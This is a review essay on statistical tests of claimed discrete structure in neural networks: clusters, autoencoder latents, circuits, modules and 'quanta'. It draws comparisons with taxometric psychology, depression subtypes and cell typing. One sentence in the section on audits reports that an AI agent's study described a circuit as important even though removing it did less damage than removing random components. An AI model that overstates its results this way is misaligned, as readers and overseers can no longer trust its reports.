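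The responses to continuous quantities look different. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations step by step between average positions for neighbouring days, temperatures and colours, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. The results are compatible, because moving between neighbouring values of one quantity is quite different from moving between two unrelated prompts. To test a claimed boundary, a researcher can compare how abruptly the output changes across it with how abruptly it changes over equally long moves within each supposed category. If the changes are equally abrupt, they are not evidence that the boundary separates discrete categories.

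### Are the features of a 3D model discrete states?

*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, ICLR 2026) makes one of the most direct claims of discreteness. The researchers studied Dora-VAE, a network that compresses and reconstructs 3D objects. For each of 53,000 objects, the network picks 4,096 points and computes 64 numbers for each. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 512 latents on these vectors, with eight active on average. Many latents were active in stripes along one axis of the object. Three numbers would be enough to give a point's position, so the researchers conclude that the model represents position in discrete states instead.

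They tested this by choosing 16 latents for each object and removing each one in 20 steps, measuring the error in the reconstructed object at every step. This gave 848,000 response curves. Many were S-shaped: the error changed little at first, rose rapidly and then levelled off. The larger a latent's total effect, the more its curve resembled a step.

The main text relies on smoothed density plots and on how far the steepest part of each curve stands out from the slopes of similar curves. It does not report a test of unimodality, such as the dip test, for these results. The steepness measure needs a baseline, because the largest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The increase with the size of the effect is more informative, but there is another explanation for it.

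An autoencoder should produce these stripes from a continuous position. As in the circle example, it has enough latents (512) to spread many along each axis, but only about eight are active at once. The rule that keeps only the strongest latents then makes a smooth response look like an on-off state. The network's input may also contribute. Dora-VAE receives coordinates through a positional encoding, which usually consists of sine and cosine waves. A latent that follows one of these waves and is active only above a cut-off would produce evenly spaced stripes.

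So the autoencoder, rather than the 3D model, may have made position discrete. A simple control would be to train the same autoencoder on positional encodings of points spread evenly through a cube. If it produces similar stripes, the original stripes are not evidence of states in Dora-VAE.

A nonlinear decoder could account for the S-shaped curves. The decoder estimates whether each place in space is inside the object. Suppose it does so by turning a score into a probability with the usual logistic function, and the score falls steadily as the researcher removes a latent. Nothing about the latent is discrete, but the squared error, as a share of its final value, behaves like this:

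| Change in score | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 100% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (from 1 to −1) | 6% | 25% | 59% | 100% |
| Large (from 5 to −5) | 0.5% | 25% | 86% | 100% |

The error rises slowly at first in both cases because it is squared. It levels off after the large change because the probability cannot fall below zero. So a continuous latent with a larger effect has a more step-like curve, the pattern that Miao and colleagues present as evidence of discreteness. Repeating the removals along random directions with equally large effects would show how much of the pattern comes from the decoder.

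The points where the curves reach half of their final error form one peak for high-impact latents and two for low-impact latents. The researchers suggest that the model shifts interference between features onto the less important ones. But they also found that each low-impact latent has a single peak, early for some and late for others, so the two peaks come from differences between latents, not from two states of any one latent.

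The interventions do show that the latents' directions affect the reconstruction. When the researchers removed a latent for one end of an axis, parts of the object disappeared there and appeared elsewhere instead of sliding across. When they replaced one latent with another, parts moved to the new region and kept their shape. But tiling also predicts such jumps. On the circle, weakening the active latent moves a point straight towards the centre, not along the circle to the next time of day. To look for a continuous path, the researchers would have to follow the activations as an object moves in small steps.

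A unimodality test could help, but only if it uses the activations' positions along a latent's direction before the autoencoder's cut-off, with points spread evenly through space. Two peaks there would be evidence that the 3D model itself separates a feature into on and off. Two peaks in the reconstruction errors would not be, because those errors would pile up at both ends for any decoder that levels off. Activation strengths after the cut-off are also unsuitable, because the cut-off can leave an artificial gap between zero and the smallest active strength.

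## Circuits and modules against random alternatives

A circuit claim divides the network itself into the components that carry out a task and the rest. Researchers have made similar claims about modules, which are groups of neurons connected mainly to one another, and about separate skills. Like claims about clusters and latents, these claims need a comparison. Here, the comparison is with parts chosen at random or with networks that lack the structure.

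### Where a circuit ends

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and each edge carries the output of one component to a later one. A circuit is a subset of the edges.

To run a circuit on its own, the researcher has to replace the signals on all the other edges. The researcher can set them to zero, use averages over many prompts, or use the signals from an altered prompt. In the "greater-than" task, for example, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and the altered prompt has 1901 in place of 1973.

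The details of the replacement can change the result. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examines a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The circuit's score rises with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and matches the published figure of 87% with only about four prompts.

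Many methods define a circuit by removing every edge whose loss changes the output by less than a threshold. If edge effects fell into two groups, negligible and large, any threshold between the groups would give the same circuit, but if the effects fall off gradually, the circuit depends on the threshold. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tried thresholds spaced a factor of 2.5 apart. One step up or down from the chosen threshold changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two to three. Size was therefore roughly inversely proportional to the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a clear gap between two groups. A dip test on the logarithms of the edge effects would check for a gap more directly.

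### Tests of six published circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two synthetic circuits, which a compiler had built into small transformers, and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits are in toy models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

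Their three strict tests take the ideal circuit as the null hypothesis:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (the circuit preserves the mechanism) | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of inputs | Distance of the observed share from 50% |
| Independence (the mechanism is only in the circuit) | Without the circuit, the network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | A measure of dependence, compared with its values after shuffling the scores |
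| Minimality (no edge is superfluous) | Removing a given edge matters more than removing at least 90% of random extra edges | Share of random extra edges that matter less |

For the minimality test, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in score. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, then compare these changes with the change from removing each original edge. The circuit fails if any original edge is found superfluous after a Bonferroni correction.

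| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is unclear because Shi and colleagues list it as a pass in their main results, but report in an appendix that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differed significantly from the random ones.

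The null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit can pass because the test has little power. The induction data had only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. The minimality test is less prone to this problem because a researcher can always draw more random edges.

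The equivalence test is also an odd measure of whether a circuit preserves a mechanism, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every input fails, while one that is far better on half the inputs and far worse on the rest passes. The four discovered circuits outscored their models on 3–24% of inputs. The synthetic circuits match their models exactly, so every comparison is a tie and the test could not run on them. Their passes in that column follow from how they were built and do not validate the test.

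Shi and colleagues also ran two more lenient tests. The null hypothesis in these is that the circuit does not clearly beat random ones, so passing requires evidence that it does. The first tests whether the circuit is closer to the full model's behaviour than at least 90% of random circuits, which are built from random paths from input to output. They generated 100 random circuits, and the real one has to beat at least 96 of them to pass at the 0.05 level.

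The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% of the size of the whole model. This is easier than it sounds, because even a random circuit that large will usually miss some of the edges a task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 0.9, only about 0.5% of random circuits will contain all 50. The result shows that some edges matter much more than others, but it would be the same if the importance of edges fell off gradually, with no boundary anywhere.

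The other lenient test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random edges. Removing each of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing equally large random sets of edges from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed the test when the random edges came from the whole model. Strangely, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement signals came from altered prompts, but not when they were zero. Damage alone is therefore a poor guide to how much of a mechanism a circuit contains.

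At least two published circuits were larger than necessary. Removing about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, or about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, had little effect on how well that circuit matched the model.

### Modules and shuffled weights

A module claim is about the wiring. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. The researchers trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers, removed 90% of the weights (pruning), and divided the neurons into four groups with spectral clustering. They scored the division by its normalised cut:

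n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is each neuron's total connection strength, summed over the group. Each term is the share of a group's connection strength that leads out of it, so a low n-cut means well-separated groups. Choosing seven or ten groups gave similar results, but choosing two did not.

For the null model, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and repeated the clustering each time. A network with no special arrangement would beat all 320 shuffles about once in 321 attempts, by the same reasoning as in the test against randomised networks. Dividing the published n-cuts by four gives the average share of connection strength that leaves a group:

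| Data set | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Strength leaving a group | Same, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |

The effect is statistically clear for two data sets but tiny in all of them. In the MNIST networks, half of a typical "module's" connection strength goes to other modules, and the researchers describe the networks as still rather monolithic. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were *less* clusterable than all of their shuffles. Chance can't plausibly explain that either, so training apparently made those networks less clusterable.

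Shuffling preserves the size of each layer, the number of zero weights and the exact set of values, but it destroys the pattern of connections between neurons. This removes other structure besides modules. For example, it evens out differences in neurons' total connection strength and removes any tendency for a neuron to connect to neighbouring pixels. If each neuron received input from one patch of the image, and the patches overlapped all the way across, cutting the image into four regions would break fewer connections than in a shuffled network, even though nothing separates the regions. Low-conductance sets along a line pose the same problem.

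A second kind of shuffle moved only the non-zero weights, which kept the pattern of connections. The trained networks the researchers plotted also beat these shuffles, so the pattern of connections alone does not explain the result.

The most informative control used random images with random labels. Of the 50 networks that failed to learn the labels, only seven were more clusterable than all their shuffles. When the researchers made the task small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout (a method that switches off random neurons during training) learned the labels and were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST. Clusterability therefore comes mainly with learning. But random labels have no meaningful subtasks, so a network can be this clusterable without having parts that do different meaningful jobs.

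The follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), used 12 groups and 50 shuffles. Pruning did not make small convolutional networks more clusterable than their shuffles. Larger ones trained on CIFAR-10 were usually no more clusterable than their shuffles, unless training combined pruning with dropout. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

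Filan and colleagues also tried something close to a positive control. They trained networks to add the labels of two images placed side by side, a task that rewards processing the halves separately. These networks had n-cuts further below those of their shuffles than networks shown two images of the same class did, though their raw n-cuts were no lower.

Dropout made the 2020 networks considerably more clusterable, and 29 of the 30 trained with it were more clusterable than all of their shuffled versions. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) offer an explanation that has little to do with modules in the usual sense. They grouped neurons by behavior instead of by weights in 249 small networks trained on MNIST. Dropout raised the modularity score of these networks too, mainly by making the neurons in each group near-copies of one another. This redundancy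 might well protect a network against the loss of any one neuron.

Lange and colleagues score a grouping of neurons by comparing the similarity within groups with what the neurons' overall similarities would predict. Putting every neuron in one group scores zero, so the best score is never negative, and a positive value is not evidence of modules. They therefore used 500 untrained networks as a reference.

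They also found that the grouping depends on how similarity between neurons is defined. Neurons that responded to the same inputs often had different effects on the output, and the two definitions gave groups with little overlap. This mismatch was already present in the untrained networks. Anyone reporting a network's modules has to say which definition they used, since the other would probably put the boundaries elsewhere.

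### Skills as quanta

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network learns comes in indivisible skills and facts, which they call quanta. Their aim was to explain why the average loss falls smoothly as models grow while some abilities appear suddenly. Suppose the k-th most common quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and a model has learned the first n. The avoidable loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the quanta it lacks:

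Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α

A smooth power law can be the sum of many small jumps, as it was for networks trained on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks. It can also be the sum of smooth curves, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this may be the simpler explanation for language models.

To look for quanta in a real model, they took 10,000 tokens that a very small Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, which describes how a small change to each weight would affect that prediction. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions, so they used spectral clustering to group the tokens by the angles between their gradients. Many of the clusters make sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers.

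The main examples come from a run with 400 clusters. Michaud and colleagues set that number in advance and note that it is unclear which number to use. The method also puts each token in exactly one cluster, which assumes that each prediction uses only one quantum. They call this assumption "likely unrealistic", since the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes.

The evidence comes from the sizes of the clusters. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the theory predicts a slope of about −1.08, and the measured slope is −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the theory, but most clusters consist of predictions of a single token, and word frequencies also follow a power law with a slope near −1. Grouping the tokens by identity alone would show how much of the match word frequencies explain.

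Neither the slope nor the sensible clusters test whether quanta are separate or how many there are. A researcher could test the number by running the method on simulated gradients with the same covariance but no clusters, and checking whether the preferred number keeps rising with more tokens. The artificial task would make a good positive control because the correct number there is 500. To test separateness, the researcher could disable the weights that matter most to one cluster and see whether only that cluster's predictions get worse.

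To test whether a model learns each quantum all at once, Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models of each size with different seeds and checking whether the average loss on a token falls smoothly. But the average will fall smoothly even for a skill learned suddenly if the model size at which the skill appears varies slightly between seeds. The spread between runs is more informative. At an intermediate size, an all-or-nothing skill should divide the runs into those that have it and those that don't, which a dip test could detect given enough runs.

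### Thousands of analyses of one task

Besides random alternatives, it is useful to compare a circuit with the one a different competent researcher would have found. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) made this comparison in a preregistered study of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Mahale listed seven choices an analyst has to make, including the discovery method, the replacement signals, the evaluation metric and the size threshold, and took every option from published code. One of the discovery methods crashed on every attempt. The remaining combinations of options gave 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 returned a circuit.

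A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each claim described the circuit as mainly in early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate, which is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different claims, was 0.73. With nine possible claims, the maximum is 0.89. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in early layers (41%), followed by a sparse circuit in late layers (28%).

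If everyone used the same metric, the flip rate would fall by 0.14, to 0.59. Standardising any other single choice would lower it by about 0.03 at most.

Much of the flipping comes from differences in size. Between circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same sizes, so the methods are finding something beyond chance. But nearly all of the remaining disagreement is about which layers perform the computation. The average also understates the flip rate for smaller circuits, because the 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges all led to the same claim. For circuits of 10 to 200 edges, the flip rate was between 0.34 and 0.58, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for random ones.

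These rates reflect Mahale's grid more than published research, because the grid counts every combination equally, however rarely researchers use it. A third of the circuits have only ten edges, and accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. If a correct answer means preferring the right one of two names, 51% is no better than guessing, and few researchers would publish such a circuit. Repeating the analysis with only the circuits that recover most of the model's performance would give a fairer estimate.

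### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can differ in their edges and still describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. With five Pythia models and three repetitions, this gave 75 circuits. Each outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of edges. Random sets are easy to outperform because their edges need not form a path from input to output.

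Circuits for words in different frequency bands shared 37–76% of their combined edges, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band shared slightly more, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. At first sight, this suggests that the models use different circuits for rare and common words.

The researchers then isolated the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to the edges common to all five conditions. If these band-specific edges were specialized, those from the rare-word band, for example, should help mainly with rare words. But band-specific edges helped the other bands 81–97% as much as their own. Most also did not reappear when the researchers repeated the extraction for the same band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy, except in the smallest model,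 where the estimate is unreliable.

This finding of no difference has an unusually good positive control. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token decides whether to copy from the prompt or answer from memory. In six models, direct interventions confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same pipeline found circuits that shared only 21% of their edges across rules, compared with 79% within a rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The control uses tiny models with a very clean division between rules, so the pipeline could still miss subtler specialisation. It also keeps or drops an edge for all token positions at once, which could hide differences between positions.

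Mahale argues that this explanation does not cover the IOI circuits, because they barely agree on which prompts they get right. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is not yet strong evidence, because the smallest circuits hardly perform the task and two of the seven choices change the prompts. The calculation needs repeating on accurate circuits with identical prompts.

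The two studies also differ in that Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. In Mahale's study, the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges. There is also a hint of sensitivity to the method in the copying study, where a second discovery method, given the same number of edges, chose sets that overlapped with the first method's by 28–60% and performed far worse.

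That second method also ranks edges by importance, which provides an independent check on the circuit's boundary. The edges common to all five conditions ranked well inside the cut-off, while the band-specific ones mostly ranked beyond it or close to it. For this task, there is good evidence that the central edges belong in the circuit, but which edges fall just inside or just outside the boundary depends largely on the threshold and the sample.

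## How often published claims would pass

A limited search found no count of how often interpretability researchers test their clusters, latents or circuits against a null model, or of how often such claims pass. Any estimate has to come from individual retests and from other sciences where researchers have tested many similar claims.

### The claims examined so far

| Kind of claim | Test run | Outcome | Test missing |
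|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters: ten token categories | Abrahao's covariance-matched Gaussians | Separation only 1.1–1.75 times that of the Gaussians | A p-value, and a test for gaps |
| Clusters: two groups of time metaphors in models' outputs | Several clustering methods and content labels | More than two clusters, but one dominant image | Comparison with a single population |
| Clusters: 510 groups of tokens in a tiny model | Matching with latents from a larger model | Half matched | The same search on a matched Gaussian |
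| Sub-concepts: two to five per image feature | BIC, with a bird-and-car control | The control worked | Features known to hold one concept |
| Sub-concepts: 5 to 15 clusters per steered concept | None | None | Any test of the clusters |
| Latents as learned features | Randomised networks | Similar explanation scores in the largest model, but different spread over tokens | A test for tiling |
| Latents as the right directions | Dictionaries with random parts | Trained ones explained more variance in 30 of 30 comparisons and predicted better in 21 | Recurrence on matched Gaussian data |
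| Latents with next-token labels | Removal, compared with control latents | Support for 45% of 405 labels | A test for tiling |
| Triangles of beliefs | Levinson's null groups of latents | 5 of 13 candidates and 0 of 3 null groups passed | More null groups, and a fairer test for tiling |
| Discrete states in a 3D model | Response curves, with no test of unimodality | Many S-shaped curves | A dip test before the autoencoder's cut-off |
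| Circuits: four found in trained models | Strict tests, and comparison with random circuits | Each failed a strict test, but at least two beat large random circuits | A test for a gap in edge effects |
| Modules in small image classifiers | 320 shuffles of the weights | 18 of 30 networks beat every shuffle, mostly by little | A null that keeps overlapping local connections |
| Skills: 400 "quanta" | Slope of the cluster sizes | Compatible with the theory | Any test of the number |

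Seven of the thirteen rows include a comparison with something that lacks the claimed structure. No one has reported a clear pass for any of them on a test that separates distinct units from pieces of a continuum.

The table's rows are not a random sample of the literature. Some claims were tested because somebody doubted them, and doubtful claims should fail more often. Others are included because it is easy to say which test they lack. A report of "two clusters" is also easier to check than one that only names the groups visible in a plot. Small open models such as GPT-2 and Pythia appear often because anyone can download them. The rows also count different things, since one covers 405 labels and another covers four circuits, so dividing passes by rows would not give a meaningful pass rate.

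*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects many more failures, including circuit-finding methods that return plausible explanations for random networks. But a list of failures doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't include how many claims were tested.

### Two audits of interpretability research

The closest thing to a census of published claims covers causal claims. An experiment supports a causal claim only if certain conditions, called identification assumptions, hold. For example, if a researcher steers a model with a latent and the output changes, the change shows that the latent's direction matters. To conclude that the latent is one of the model's own units, the researcher must also assume that the dictionary divides the activations the way the model does.

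Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods stated these assumptions. None had a section that set them out, though six discussed them in part. The other four did not state them. In five of the ten, the researchers treated a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without separating the two.

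Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so they don't offer these counts as estimates for the field. They also report no dedicated section in any of 30 papers coded by two people. This adds little evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section.

The audit did not check for cluster tests, but some of the unstated assumptions are closely related to discreteness. One is that a latent cannot be broken down into simpler ones. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues in which latents from a larger dictionary were combinations of latents from a smaller one.

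In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) evaluated 30 research outputs with an AI agent that read the reports and ran the code. Other AI agents had produced 20 of the outputs, ten replicating known results and ten studying open questions. The other ten were repositories by human researchers.

The most common consistency failure was missing statistical significance, where key results lacked error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, or a clear explanation of them. Bai and colleagues don't give its rate in their text, but their other figures imply a range. The consistency checks failed 27.3% of the time on average, which is 41 failures if all five items count equally across the 30 outputs. Three items account for 16 of these, leaving 25 for missing significance and one less common failure, so between 13 and 25 of the 30 outputs had missing significance.

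This count is strict because an output failed an item if any of three runs of the agent failed it, but it is also lenient because error bars could be enough to pass without a null model. In one of the AI-generated studies, removing the proposed circuit for unanswerable questions had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components as a control, yet the write-up still described the circuit as important.

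### When psychologists added simulated comparisons

Psychologists have long argued about whether people come in types or differ only by degree. Since the late 1970s they have tested this with taxometric methods, which look for a boundary in the relations between several measurements. One common method sorts people by one measurement and splits the list at successive points. At each split, the researcher subtracts the average of a second measurement below the split from the average above it. If there are two types, the difference should be largest at the split that separates them. If people differ only by degree, the difference is usually smallest in the middle and larger towards the ends.

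Researchers at first judged these curves by eye, and nine of the first ten taxometric studies of personality supported a type. But skewed measurements can produce a type-like curve from a pure dimension. Later researchers therefore simulated two comparison data sets, one with types and one with a dimension, and matched both to the real data's spread, skew and correlations. They ran the same analysis on all three and computed an index:

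CCFI = d_dimension / (d_dimension + d_types)

Each d is the typical distance between the real curve and the curve from that kind of simulated data. An index above 0.55 supports types, one below 0.45 supports a dimension, and anything in between is ambiguous.

In personality research, 60 of 92 findings (65.2%) supported types when researchers did not use simulated comparison data, compared with 4 of 102 (3.9%) when they did. Two of those four concerned sexual orientation, which few psychologists would call a personality trait.

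The two figures come from different studies, often of different traits, so they do not show that most of the old findings reversed on retesting. But the gap also appears within single traits. For anxiety sensitivity, the fear of anxiety symptoms, all 11 findings made without simulated data supported a type, and none of the nine made with it did. The index also does not appear to be biased against types. In 100,000 simulated data sets, half of them with types, it gave a clear answer 94.8% of the time and was 99.4% accurate at telling data sets with types from those without.

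*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 findings that used the index to study personality, mental disorders and other differences between people. Findings favouring dimensions outnumbered those favouring types five to one. Six variables remained plausible types, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder.

The case for autism as a category has since become less certain. In *Categories or dimensions?* (October 2026), Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues reviewed 85 taxometric analyses from 14 studies, mainly of autism, ADHD and language disorders. In 31 of the analyses, the researchers had merged, or probably merged, people recruited in different ways. Of these, 20 supported categories, compared with 8 of the other 54. The results favored dimensions for ADHD and language impairment, and nearly all the evidence for autism as a category came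 from merged samples.

Toffalini and colleagues used a simulation to show how merging groups creates false categories. They drew 1,000 people from a population in which one trait varied continuously, then added 1,000 more from the top 1%. The index was at least 0.80 in all 1,000 repetitions, and a model with two Gaussian components consistently had a better BIC than a model with one. Without the added group, the median index was 0.47 and the one-component model had the better BIC.

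So matching the comparison data to the real sample does not correct for a badly chosen sample. Pooling harmful and harmless prompts that researchers collected separately carries the same risk as the temperature prompts described earlier.

### Subtypes of depression

In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues reported four biological subtypes of depression, based on brain scans, that predicted how patients responded to magnetic stimulation therapy. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, applied the same procedure to 187 other patients. From about 37,700 brain-connectivity measures, they selected the 150 most correlated with symptoms and combined them into two scores that tracked symptoms as closely as possible. Then they clustered the patients by these scores.

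The best solution had three clusters. Dinga and colleagues repeated the clustering on samples from a single Gaussian with the same covariance, keeping the best clustering score from each sample. The real clusters did not score significantly better than the Gaussian ones on either of two measures (p = 0.45 and p = 0.19). The step before the clustering did not generalize either, since its first score correlated at 0.99 with symptoms in the patients used to construct it but at only 0.07 in held-out patients.

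This does not refute the original subtypes. A quarter of the new patients had an anxiety disorder without depression, many had mild symptoms or none, and a sample of 187 could miss weakly separated groups. Drysdale and colleagues had also found similar symptom profiles in 92 further patients. But they never tested whether a single population could have produced their clusters, and a continuous score could also predict treatment response.

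In *Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis*, Beijers, van Loo and colleagues (2022) examined how much such subtypes depend on the analyst's choices. A specification curve shows the results of every reasonable version of an analysis side by side. They ran 1,200 cluster analyses on 31 blood proteins from 688 patients with depression, varying the algorithm, the distance measure and the rule for choosing the number of clusters.

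The median result was one cluster. Three of the algorithms always found one cluster, but k-means did so in only 5 of 150 analyses, so anyone who used k-means alone would almost certainly have reported subtypes. Beijers and colleagues generated random data sets for the null model by drawing each protein's values independently, which removes the correlations between proteins. No number of clusters was more common in the real data than in these random data sets.

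The method can miss real groups, however. When the researchers added 426 healthy people, two-cluster results were still no more common than in random data, even though they had chosen proteins whose average levels differed between patients and healthy people. In simulated data, 65.5% of the analyses found the right number of clusters when there were two clean ones, 25.4% when there were ten clean ones, and 0.9% when there were ten noisy, overlapping ones. Many claims in interpretability involve ten groups or more, so a scattered specification curve would be weak evidence against them.

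### Types of cell

Biologists who classify cells by their active genes have had more success. *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data* (2023) extends the tree-based version of SigClust to this kind of data. In large collections of cells from the human lung and the mouse cerebellum, the test found several cases of over-clustering, in which researchers had split one population into several, and recovered cell types that experiments had confirmed. In *Single-cell RNA sequencing of the holothurian regenerating intestine*, a study of sea cucumbers, the same kind of test supported 11 of 13 clusters.

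Even among neuron types, fine divisions are less secure than broad ones. In *Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics*, Harris, Hochgerner and colleagues (2018) sorted 3,663 mouse neurons into 10 major groups and 49 clusters, using the BIC to choose the number of clusters. They matched 41 of the clusters to known cell types. But some clusters were neighboring parts of a continuum, and several classes that earlier researchers had described as discrete were ranges along it.

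Another check uses two kinds of data from the same cells. *Single nucleus multi-omics identifies human cortical cell regulatory genome diversity* clustered neurons by chemical marks on their DNA and measured how far each held-out cell's gene activity was from its cluster's average. This error fell as the number of clusters rose, then increased once the divisions became too fine. The check detects excessive splitting, but a continuum cut into a few pieces would still pass.

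### Do these rates carry over to neural networks?

Claims of discrete structure should pass more often for neural networks than for personalities, because real units should be much easier to confirm. An interpretability researcher can write a thousand prompts that fall between two proposed categories, while a psychologist can't create people who fall halfway between two diagnoses. The researcher can also collect millions of activations and change any of them to see the effect.

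Some of what networks process is also discrete, such as tokens and the language of most documents. Psychological traits usually depend on many small genetic and environmental influences, which tend to add up to smooth distributions. Cells may be the better comparison for broad divisions, and psychology for claimed subtypes within a single concept.

Other differences suggest a lower pass rate. Taxometric studies usually test a single boundary, for a trait named in advance, with a handful of measurements. Interpretability researchers search thousands of dimensions and often many layers. They also tend to claim a particular number of units, which is harder to establish than that one boundary exists. Null models are rare in interpretability, as they were in personality research when most findings supported types.

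Large samples can raise or lower the pass rate, because they make it easier to reject a slightly wrong null model but harder to support a claim of an exact number of components. The fall from 65.2% to 3.9% is therefore better evidence of how much the choice of comparison matters than of the pass rate itself.

### Expected pass rates

The figures below are judgements, not measurements. Unless stated otherwise, a claim passes if it beats a null model that allows for a plausible continuum, on data that the researcher did not use to find the units.

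The share of claims that pass would also differ from the share that are true. Suppose one in ten claims is true, and a test passes 80% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. Then 12.5% of all claims would pass, and 36% of the passing claims would be false.

- Claims that activations do not form a single Gaussian cloud would nearly always pass a test against that cloud, which means very little.
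- Groups that follow a discrete property of the input, such as its language, would pass perhaps three times in four, though the boundary would often come from the text.
- Sub-concepts, such as several kinds of refusal, would pass perhaps one time in ten. That is between the 3.9% for personality and the roughly one in six in Haslam and colleagues' wider collection. An exact number of sub-concepts would hold up less often, perhaps one time in twenty.
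- Whole dictionaries of latents would usually beat random controls on at least one measure. Perhaps a third of individual labelled latents would both recur across training runs and have the effect that their label implies. There is too little evidence to guess how many of those would also pass a good test for tiling.
- Circuits would usually beat random sets of edges, as most have so far. Perhaps one in ten would keep nearly the same edges under a different threshold or discovery method, although a central core might survive more often.
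- Modules would beat shuffled weights in perhaps half of small networks, usually by a small margin. Far fewer would prove to be parts that do separate jobs, unless the training task itself had separate parts.

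## Standards for claiming discrete structure

Several researchers have proposed reporting standards for interpretability, but most are general. A paper could follow them and still report clusters in data that form a single cloud of points. A claim of discrete structure also needs a test of exactly what it states.

### Proposals so far

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the most detailed list of standards. Researchers would first declare which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will score errors. They would then report the residual risk, the error that remains with the best explanation of that kind. If the explanation sorts activations into three groups, the residual risk could be the error in predicting the model's output from the group alone. A high residual risk would mean that the groups omit much of the information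 needed to predict the output, even if they are well separated. Researchers would also report uncertainty and test the result against explicit null models, several of which require at most one extra pass through the network.

If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. In a toy example, a network copies its input (0 or 1) to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the output perfectly. The two circuits are the same size, so a preference for small circuits doesn't help researchers choose between them. Setting each node by hand shows that both affect the output.

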